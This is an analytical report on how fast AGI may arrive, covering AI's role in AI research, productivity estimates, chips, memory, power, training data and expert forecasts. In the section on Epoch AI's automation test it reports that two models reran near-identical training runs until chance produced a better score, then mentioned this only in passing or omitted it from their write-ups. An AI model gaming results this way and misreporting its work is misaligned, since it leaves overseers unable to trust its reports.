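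### What AI leads, and what it can do alone

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these estimates, and models may misjudge who led a piece of work. The estimates also don't measure how important the work was.

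Even taken at face value, 26% is too small a share to explain the acceleration. If AI did 26% of the tasks with no human help, people could put only 1.35 times as much labour into each remaining task, and progress would speed up by less than that because it also depends on compute. Most of AI's contribution must therefore come from helping with work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

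*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI models do research without human researchers. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for improving a language model after pretraining. It compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

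Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method slowed training and seems to be copied from earlier work. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's omitted it. A company that used such results would need people to check them, which would take up some of the time that AI saves.

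Models also had difficulties beyond coming up with ideas. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still fell short of it, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar trouble in two case studies, where AI agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

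The Epoch AI test shows that the public models of summer 2026 could not be relied on to do original research on their own. It does not show that AI is unable to do such research, because it covers only one invention and does not include Anthropic's strongest internal models.

These findings are consistent with METR's. A research team can move much faster when AI writes its code, finds its bugs and runs its experiments, even if the same AI would waste compute when working alone. METR measured progress at a company where people choose the problems and reject bad results. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Progress can therefore speed up well before AI replaces researchers, and planners who wait for a fully automated laboratory before preparing would miss the acceleration that is already happening.

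### From faster employees to faster progress

Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity gains are much higher than METR's estimate of the company's acceleration. In informal polls in October 2026, staff estimated on average that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and an employee who works faster does not speed up the company by the same amount.

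Productivity can mean several things in such surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict definition. AI makes a company's employees four times as productive if the company would be just as happy to give up AI and have every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as programming. By that standard, Redwood thought it very unlikely that Mythos had produced the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported.

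In a May 2026 survey by METR, technical workers said AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 (both figures are medians). The gap may exist because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time.

Counts of computer code have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that by the second quarter of 2026 its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR found a way to convert the figure. In the simplest version of its calculation:

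**gain in a researcher's productivity = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding)**

For instance, if coding takes 30% of a researcher's time, producing eight times as much code makes the researcher about 1.9 times as productive. Productivity rises much less than code output because AI makes code faster to write, so researchers write more of it, including code of little value, while the rest of their work takes as long as before. METR found that the result hardly changes with different assumptions about how well extra code can replace other kinds of work.

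A gain in researchers' productivity does not translate directly into faster progress, because research also needs compute. The writer Benjamin Todd made this point in May 2026, when independent estimates of the gain in labour productivity were around 1.6, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

### Does compute for experiments limit the speed-up?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and every company has a limited number of chips. If AI can write an experiment in minutes but running it takes a week on a thousand chips, the number of chips limits how fast research goes. With ten times as many researchers, more experiments would be waiting for chips. This is why extra labour speeds up research so little in Kwa's model.

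The results of Gundlach and colleagues strengthen the argument. Researchers short of chips would like to replace a few large experiments with many small ones, but small experiments can miss the methods that matter most. Even if researchers find a good method, they might not have enough compute to benefit from it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, automated researchers could invent a decade's worth of algorithms in a month, but their company would have to wait for more chips to benefit from most of them.

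One reply to the argument that compute limits algorithmic progress is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They choose more promising ideas, catch bugs before a run begins and stop failing runs early. AI can make the code that runs on the chips more efficient, and has already beaten the best human programmers at some of this work. A company can also move chips from other uses to research. Compute would still be limited, but each chip would produce more progress.

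METR's estimate gives this reply some support. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast while physical compute grows no faster than before, all of the extra speed must come from algorithms. In the middle case, total growth rises from 1.1 to 1.87 powers of ten a year. Physical compute still contributes 0.6, so algorithmic efficiency must grow by 1.27 instead of 0.5, about 2.5 times as fast. Under the middle settings of Kwa's model, that would take nearly 100 times the labour, whereas even Anthropic's enthusiastic employees reported only 12 times.

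One possible explanation is that experiment compute limits research less than Kwa assumed. If so, acceleration can continue. Another is that Anthropic gave a larger share of its chips to experiments, in which case acceleration will slow when there are no more chips to move. The benchmark index may also exaggerate the progress. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because of the redactions.

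METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. A plan for early AGI should therefore not count on a shortage of experiment compute to slow progress in 2027. The shortage is more likely to cause delays in later years, when companies may have used up the easy ways to save compute and will depend more on how quickly they can get new chips.

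## Chips, memory, storage and power

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips, which they install in data centres together with memory, disks and power equipment. A shortage of any of these slows the growth of physical compute, and therefore progress towards AGI. Memory is the scarcest of them in 2026. Power and money may be harder to get later in the decade.

### Where the growth in training compute comes from

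The compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 4.4-fold yearly growth since 2010, and forecasters have usually assumed four- to fivefold growth. The middle case in the earlier formula uses fourfold growth. With fivefold growth, a 10,000-fold gap would close in 3.3 years instead of 3.6. The most recent part of the trend is the least certain, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025.

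| What is growing | Growth per year | Powers of ten per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.40 |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 0.17 |
| Length of the largest training runs, since 2020 | 1.4× | 0.15 |

Training compute has grown because developers have used more chips, faster chips and longer runs. For models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Together these multiply to 3.6-fold growth in compute a year. The direct estimate is 4.2-fold, and the two differ because Epoch AI lacks some of the figures for many models. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs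 for a third and faster chips for the rest.

Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold, which together give 5.2-fold growth, close to the measured rate. About three quarters of the growth therefore comes from higher spending.

Training runs cannot usefully keep getting longer, because better chips and algorithms appear while a run is under way, and a competitor who waits for them can start later and still finish with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months and expects developers to reach that limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to 3.6-fold, unless developers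 added chips faster or spread each run over more data centres.

The largest developers have also been growing faster than the chip industry that supplies them, which they can do only by taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years and could not keep outgrowing the total for much longer.

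After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry's. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If chips kept improving at the current rate, quadrupling compute each year would require spending $2.7 trillion the following year and $7.2 trillion the year after. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow that fast only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy.

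### Memory holds the running model

An AI chip calculates with numbers that it reads from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and expensive kind of memory mounted beside the processor. A model can run at full speed only if all of its parameters are in HBM. A model with 2 trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs about 2 terabytes. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so one copy of the model needs at least seven chips.

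Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model whose 1 trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each.

One copy of a model can serve many users at once, but each conversation needs some memory of its own. As the model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) in a cache, so the chips don't have to calculate them again. For Kimi K2.6, a request of 8,000 tokens needs a cache of about 280 megabytes. An agent working with 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 gigabytes, so the caches for 110 such agents take up as much memory as the model itself.

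Memory also affects speed. Chips have to read the parameters again for each step of generating an answer, and they often spend longer waiting for data than calculating. Epoch AI therefore uses memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, as a rough measure of how much AI the world can run. The total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year. Because compute has grown more slowly, Epoch AI expects the capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. Available signs of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, have been growing about tenfold a year.

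The market research firm TrendForce expects HBM4, a new generation of this memory, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, memory for one copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model would cost $48,000 to $88,000, and memory for a million copies would cost $48 billion to $88 billion. A company could therefore deploy AGI internally well before it had enough memory to run it at scale. A memory shortage would do less to delay the first deployment than to limit how many AI researchers the company could run and how many customers it could serve.

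### Storage holds the data

Bulk storage seldom limits training on text, because training data can be stored on flash drives and hard disks, which are much cheaper than HBM. A common estimate for the world's usable public text is 300 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes each, they take up about 1,200 terabytes, which would fit on 24 of the 50-terabyte hard drives that Seagate will start qualifying in 2027 (Shilov, 2026, *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027*).

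Written records of what AI agents do would not change this by much. An agent that reads and writes a million tokens a day produces 4 megabytes of text, so a million of these agents would produce about 1.5 petabytes a year.

Assuming one gigabyte per hour, a billion hours of compressed video would take up an exabyte, over 800 times as much as all that text. Recordings of agents' screens could take up just as much. An exabyte would fill 20,000 of the new Seagate drives, which would be expensive but possible for a large company to buy. *Western Digital's HDD production for 2026 is already sold out* (Maruccia, 2026) reports that three long-term contracts with the company already cover several exabytes. Storage could make training on video more expensive and force developers to choose what to keep, but it is unlikely to determine when AGI arrives.

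The recent rise in demand for storage comes mostly from running AI. TrendForce expects demand for data-centre flash drives, measured by capacity, to grow by more than 80% in 2026, according to *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. TrendForce attributes the growth to agents, which multiply the data that companies retrieve and cache. Kimi K2.6's cache, for example, works out to about 35,000 bytes per token, nearly 9,000 times as much as the text.

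### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory used in phones and ordinary computers, so AI companies compete with the makers of those devices for the same factories. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 45 to 50% in the last quarter of 2025, and TrendForce forecast a further rise of 90 to 95% in the next quarter, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). DRAM revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion in the same quarter a year later, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. That one quarter's revenue exceeded worldwide sales of all memory in the whole of 2024, which CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* puts at $165 billion.

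Prices are still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise 10 to 15% in the last quarter of 2026. Its quarterly forecasts for 2027 add up to a rise of 8 to 31% over the year. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects smaller increases and stable prices from about mid-2027.

Storage is scarce too. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) forecasts a 15 to 20% rise in flash prices in the same quarter. Western Digital had sold its entire 2026 output of hard drives by February, and by July Seagate had sold most of its drives through 2028. Large cloud companies can order years ahead, so these shortages mainly hurt smaller buyers, including universities and public bodies that want to test AI on their own equipment.

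Expensive memory also makes spending a misleading guide to compute, because spending can rise sharply without a large rise in compute. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies would increase their capital spending by 50% in 2027, and that DRAM and flash would take up 68% of the total, up from 47% in 2026. If so, their spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 9%, though the forecast may prove too high.

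### Packaging, power and money

AI chip manufacturers package a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), using denser wiring than ordinary packaging can provide. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging capacity limited AI chip production, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity quickly. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025.

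Memory then became the tighter limit, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. Four American chip designers bought over 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, so they can get much more only if manufacturers build new production lines. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for lines at SK Hynix, the leading producer. The same four designers used only about 12% of the most advanced processors, so they could still get more by outbidding phone and computer makers. That will be harder as the next generation of AI chips moves to the newest manufacturing process. TSMC said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion in 2026 on new capacity, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

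Experience with chip packaging suggests that a shortage of one component can ease within a year or two once manufacturers invest. A power shortage may take longer to fix, because utilities have to build lines and substations as well as generate electricity.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing chips, would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the data centre. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, and that AI would account for about three quarters of the increase. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency named slow grid connections as one of the limits on growth. Planned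 projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now support, and companies will not build all of them.

The IEA's projection implies that growth in AI compute will slow. The extra electricity for AI would equal about 43 gigawatts of continuous power, so AI's power use would grow roughly fivefold in five years. OpenAI's recent figures suggest that chips deliver about a third more compute per watt each year. By a rough calculation, these two trends would allow compute to nearly double each year, whereas the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. AI companies plan to grow much faster than the projection implies. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and has forecast more than 10 for 2027.

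Money could run short sooner, because capital spending now takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and investors. Investors became more cautious in autumn 2026. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI spending and whether it would pay off.

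Lower share prices would reduce compute mainly by leading companies to cancel projects or never begin them. Installed chips would remain, and companies have already signed contracts for much of what they will install in 2027. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the effect would appear in 2028 or later. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows no sign of companies restraining their spending up to the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, but those figures are too early to reflect the fall in share prices.

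### What a slowdown does to the date

If growth in physical compute slows from fourfold to twofold a year while algorithmic efficiency keeps growing by 0.5 powers of ten a year, total growth falls from 1.1 to 0.8 powers of ten a year. Closing a gap of 4 powers of ten then takes 5 years instead of 3.6. The delay depends on the size of the gap and on when the slowdown begins.

| Gap (powers of ten) | No slowdown | Slowdown after two years | Slowdown now |
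|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 years | 1.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 4 | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 8 | 7.3 years | 9.2 years | 10.0 years |

A slowdown that begins in two years adds nothing to the shortest wait for AGI and about two years to the longest. Limits on power and money therefore shift the late part of the distribution of arrival dates much more than the early part, and are a poor reason to set the earliest plausible date later.

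If spending on chips stopped rising, computing capacity would still grow roughly twofold a year. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, two thirds of them in that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, the total will reach about 53 million. If buyers then spent the same amount every year and performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the total would grow 1.9-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold in 2028, ignoring chips that wear out. Even if buyers halved their spending in 2027, the total would grow by almost half that year.

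A fall in spending would therefore slow the growth of compute without stopping it. The delay could be longer than the table suggests, because a shortage of chips also slows algorithmic progress.

### Why hardware is the easiest driver to watch

Outsiders can follow hardware more easily than algorithms because few companies supply it and much of it is visible. Nvidia and TSMC publish their revenue, which analysts can divide by estimated prices to estimate how many chips or wafers they sold. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Analysts can also track data centres before they open. For example, Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice as much as the largest site known in November 2026.

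Each stage of production also gives some warning of the next. Manufacturers make the processor about 16 weeks before shipping the finished chip, and package it about eight weeks before shipping. Installation can then take from a few weeks to three months. Sarma and colleagues add that compute trends follow from hardware economics, and that investors who put their own money into chips have reason to judge demand carefully. But investors still changed their minds about AI shares in the autumn, so investment plans are less reliable evidence than equipment already under construction.

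It is much harder to see what companies do with their chips. Epoch AI used the data-centre power capacity disclosed by OpenAI to estimate that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. An estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave a similar result. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, but it divides them among Google DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems, so Epoch AI cannot tell whether Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI. Sales figures also do not show how a company divides its compute between training, experiments and customers.

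### How installed chips let a new method spread

The world's existing chips make a sudden algorithmic advance more consequential, because a company can often apply it without buying more chips. Some methods need a new training run, which may take months. Others, such as a more efficient way to run a trained model, could reach all of a company's data centres almost as quickly as any other software update.

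Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newest racks of chips at the end of 2025 could together produce about 500 million tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, if each request contained 128,000 tokens. That is enough to run about 14 million agents at once at 35 tokens a second each. These racks made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. If someone turned a model of that size into AGI, its developer could run many copies without waiting for new factories, though it would have to take chips away from other uses.

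A developer with too few chips of its own can rent more. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A company with AGI could probably outbid most other users for compute, and more than half of the world's supply was in use outside the leading laboratories at the end of 2025.

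A slowdown in chip production can therefore delay AGI and still mean that more hardware is available when it arrives than if it had arrived sooner. In the example where spending stops rising after 2026, the world would have bought the equivalent of about 177 million H100s by the end of 2028, nearly nine times as many as by the end of 2025. A new method found then could spread further and faster than the same method found today. Safeguards that would take months to extend from a few copies of a model to millions need to be ready before the first deployment, even if chip sales have been weak for years.

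## Training data

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and companies cannot increase the supply of this text as they can the supply of chips. A shortage of good text would delay AGI, while a new source of training material, or a method that learns more from the same text, would bring it forward.

### How fast the demand for text grows

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token the model reads, according to Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*:

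**compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

A developer can therefore spend the same compute on a larger model or on more text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the experiment behind the usual way of dividing it. A model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and the same training compute but only a quarter as much text. The researchers concluded that developers should double the tokens whenever they double the parameters. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives:

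**tokens ≈ √(20 × compute ÷ 6)**

The amount of text needed for training grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fourfold in a year, the best model has twice as many parameters and needs twice as much text.

Suppose a developer trains on 30 trillion tokens today and the world has 300 trillion tokens worth using. If the training set doubles every year, it will reach that limit in about 3.3 years, in early 2030. The starting point is realistic, since the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) trained its two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. The size of the stock is much less certain. A stock of 100 trillion tokens would last 1.7 years, and one of 1,000 trillion would last 5.1 years.

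Developers often use more text than the formula recommends, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median model with 1 to 10 billion parameters trains on 1,040 tokens per parameter. Raising the ratio fivefold with the same compute requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, so developers would reach the limit just over a year sooner.

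### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the stock of training text comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. They multiplied the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index by the average amount of text on a page to get 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They judged 10 to 40% of this text good enough to train on, then multiplied that amount by three to five because models can be trained on the same text several times. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens in the 2024 version. They expected the largest training runs to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year.

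That forecast has not yet been tested, and the evidence since is mixed. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Villalobos and colleagues had measured, the largest training sets would have passed 80 trillion tokens by 2026, but DeepSeek's is less than half that size. The leading closed developers may use more, but they do not publish the figure. Compute is closer to the forecast, which predicted that the stock would run out when training runs reached about 5×10²⁸ operations. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used a hundredth of that. At fivefold growth a year, developers would reach the predicted level in 2028.

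OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's claim that AI companies have exhausted all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that the world has reached "peak data". Taken literally, Musk's claim does not fit the published figures. But high-quality text is scarcer than text in general, and Huang and colleagues say that it now limits pretraining more than compute does. High-quality text is even scarcer in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

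The 300 trillion figure already counts repeated training on the same text. Dividing by three to five to remove the repeats leaves 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct good text, and a training set that starts at 30 trillion tokens would grow to that size in 1 to 1.7 years.

Like limits on power and money, a shortage of text would matter most if AGI is far away. In the earlier example, a shortage halved physical compute's contribution to progress. That would delay the middle case by about six weeks if it happened in 3.3 years, or by a year if it happened in one year. If AGI is only two orders of magnitude away, even a shortage in one year would delay it by about four months. The supply of text is therefore a poor reason to move the earliest plausible date.

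### Reusing and rewriting text

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises a 2023 study, which found that about four passes over the same text work almost as well as an equal amount of fresh text, that further passes help until roughly the 16th, and that gains end at about the 40th. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that the formula fitted to those results limits the effective amount of text, no matter how many extra passes are made.

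The largest models may gain little from repeated text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that repeated text loses value faster as models grow. By their formula, at 20 tokens per parameter, repetition could roughly triple the value of the text for a model with 3 billion parameters, but add only about a fifth for one with a trillion. They tested nothing larger than 600 million parameters, so the trillion-parameter figure is a very long extrapolation. They also found that repetition helps less when a model has more text per parameter, whereas Huang and colleagues found that it helps more. Nobody outside the leading companies can say with much confidence how much a second pass over the same text would help a leading model.

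Developers can also use a model to generate training text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or over 36 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. The quality of such text is a bigger problem than the quantity. If each model learns from the previous model's output, the text can become more uniform and less realistic, though mixing in human text reduces this effect.

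Recent experiments with machine-written text are encouraging but small. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained only on synthetic text, which scored highest for factual accuracy among models of their size despite training on 10 to 140 times fewer tokens. One of them declined to answer questions about roughly 67% of the subjects its source material had not covered, compared with 7% for a model trained on web text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) generated new text from human text and got 5.2 times as many effective tokens as plain repetition. Simple paraphrasing looks less promising. Qin and colleagues estimate that it stops helping at around 7 billion parameters, but they used a small model to write the paraphrases, and a more capable one might get better results.

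Social media and private messages could also add roughly a quadrillion tokens each, but training on them would seriously violate privacy. Epoch AI estimates that images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more. With demand doubling each year, a tenfold increase would add 3.3 years of supply if the new data were as useful for training as text, but nobody has shown that it is.

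### Learning more from the same text

Compute is growing much faster than the supply of text, so methods that use more compute to learn from less text are becoming more attractive. Xu and colleagues hide random words of the training text from the model, which makes it harder for the model to memorise passages instead of learning general patterns. Huang and colleagues use latent feedback, which feeds the model's final internal state for each token into its input for the next token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combines repeated passes over the same text, larger models and stronger safeguards against memorisation with ensembling, which pools the predictions of several separately trained models.

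The table converts the results into extra time before the text runs out, assuming that demand doubles every year.

| Method | Equivalent increase in text | Time gained | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding random words | 1.3 times | 5 months | 200 to 400 million tokens |
| Latent feedback | up to 1.9 times | 11 months | up to 778 million parameters |
| Ensembling and repeated passes | 5.2 times | 2.4 years | 200 million tokens |
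| New text based on human text | 5.2 times | 2.4 years | 400 million parameters |

The gains probably overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate the total. Huang and colleagues found that an ordinary model about 1.2 times as large as their latent-feedback model does slightly better when trained with the same compute and text, so latent feedback is mainly useful when a developer wants a smaller model that is cheaper to run. DeepSeek's training set is more than 80,000 times as large as any of the text budgets counted in tokens in the table. If even one of the larger gains holds at that scale, a shortage of text could arrive years later than the simple calculation suggests.

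### Tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning depends much less on human text. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The model's own attempts become the training data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1, an earlier reasoning model, needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and solutions, from which the model generated trillions of tokens during training.

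The method works best in mathematics and programming. A computer can compare a numerical answer with the right one, or run a program against a set of tests. If checking an attempt takes one minute, a thousand machines can check 1.4 million attempts a day. The problems must also be at the right level, because a model that always fails has no successful attempts to learn from.

Feedback in other fields is slower or more expensive. Doctors may have to follow patients for a year to find out whether a treatment worked, and more computing power cannot shorten the wait. Lawyers can grade a contract in an hour, but they charge for their time and may disagree with each other. Developers can use another model as the judge, but this risks training the first model to write answers that merely look good.

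Developers can speed up slow feedback. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes training agents in simulated environments as well as real ones, which helps if the simulation resembles the real task. Experts can also write rules that a program applies to many cases. 姚's *大模型竞争进入下半场* (2026) describes a project by the company Snorkel AI and an American cancer centre to identify patients with one form of cancer. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model was 93% accurate. This costs much less than having experts label every record, but someone has to repeat the work for each new question.

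People cope with slow feedback by learning a lot from a few attempts. AI seems to be worse at this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test that uses a complex board game to measure whether models improve with experience, and the results suggest they struggle to do so.

### Why an early AGI would probably be uneven

These differences already show in current models. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), a commentary on a leading Chinese model, notes that the model excels at web development, coding and complex agent tasks but is less impressive at ordinary chat and general writing. The much longer time horizons that Redwood Research found on easily checked software tasks fit the same pattern.

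An AGI that arrived in the next two years would have had little time to learn from slow feedback. It might program far better than any human but only just match experts at negotiating or running a hospital department. It could still count as AGI, which need not match experts at everything. How uneven its abilities would be depends on whether skills learned from problems with checkable answers carry over to other work. Epoch AI thinks data might never limit progress if synthetic data proves general enough, but it also cites early evidence that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities a model already had.

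Planners should prepare first for abilities that are easy to check. Hacking is one, because a program can usually detect whether an attempt to break into a computer succeeded. Much of the engineering in AI research is another, since it is easy to measure whether a change to the code makes training faster. Planners may need better software security, protection for model weights and supervision of AI research inside companies before any system meets the full definition of AGI. Rules for AI doctors or judges can probably wait longer.

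Safety research may be among the fields where AI improves more slowly. A safeguard can pass every available test and fail only when a more capable model is in use, so there is no quick check to train on. Planners should not assume that an early AGI that writes excellent code will be equally good at making itself safe.

### How to tell when data is the limit

Data is the binding limit when new data alone would improve a model a lot but more compute alone would improve it little. A company can test this by training models both ways. Qin and colleagues' formula also lets developers estimate whether compute, data or model size is limiting a particular training run.

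Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs of a data shortage. One sign would be that published training sets stop growing while developers make more passes over them. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, calculates that making more passes over the same data becomes the best plan as data gets more expensive. A clearer sign would be that larger training runs keep improving models' mathematics and code but no longer improve their general knowledge or writing.

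The price of data is another sign, and investors are already paying more for companies that produce it. 姚 reports that the valuation of Snorkel AI, which sells specialist training data, tripled within a year to more than $3.5 billion, while the company's revenue grew 18-fold. Mecka AI, which pays people to record movements such as making coffee so that robots can learn them, reached a valuation of $500 million two years after its founding. These sums are still small compared with what companies spend on AI chips and data centres.

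As of December 2026, a shortage of good text may already be slowing pretraining, but models have kept improving. If scores in mathematics and code also levelled off while compute kept growing, that would be much stronger evidence that developers were running out of useful training data.

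## Current forecasts and the record of earlier ones

Forecasters who study the same trends in compute, algorithms and data give very different dates for AGI. Their median forecasts range from about the end of 2027 to the 2050s, although they forecast different milestones and some of the forecasts are years old.

### Who expects what

The AI Futures Project has the earliest detailed forecast. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that would make a company's human researchers unnecessary. They put the chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%, depending on the forecaster. The forecasters assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much.

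A larger panel expects AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the experts' median date for AGI was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, was 2047. The survey defined AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

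The 2050 figure applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057. The panel also had to forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after a company first uses it.

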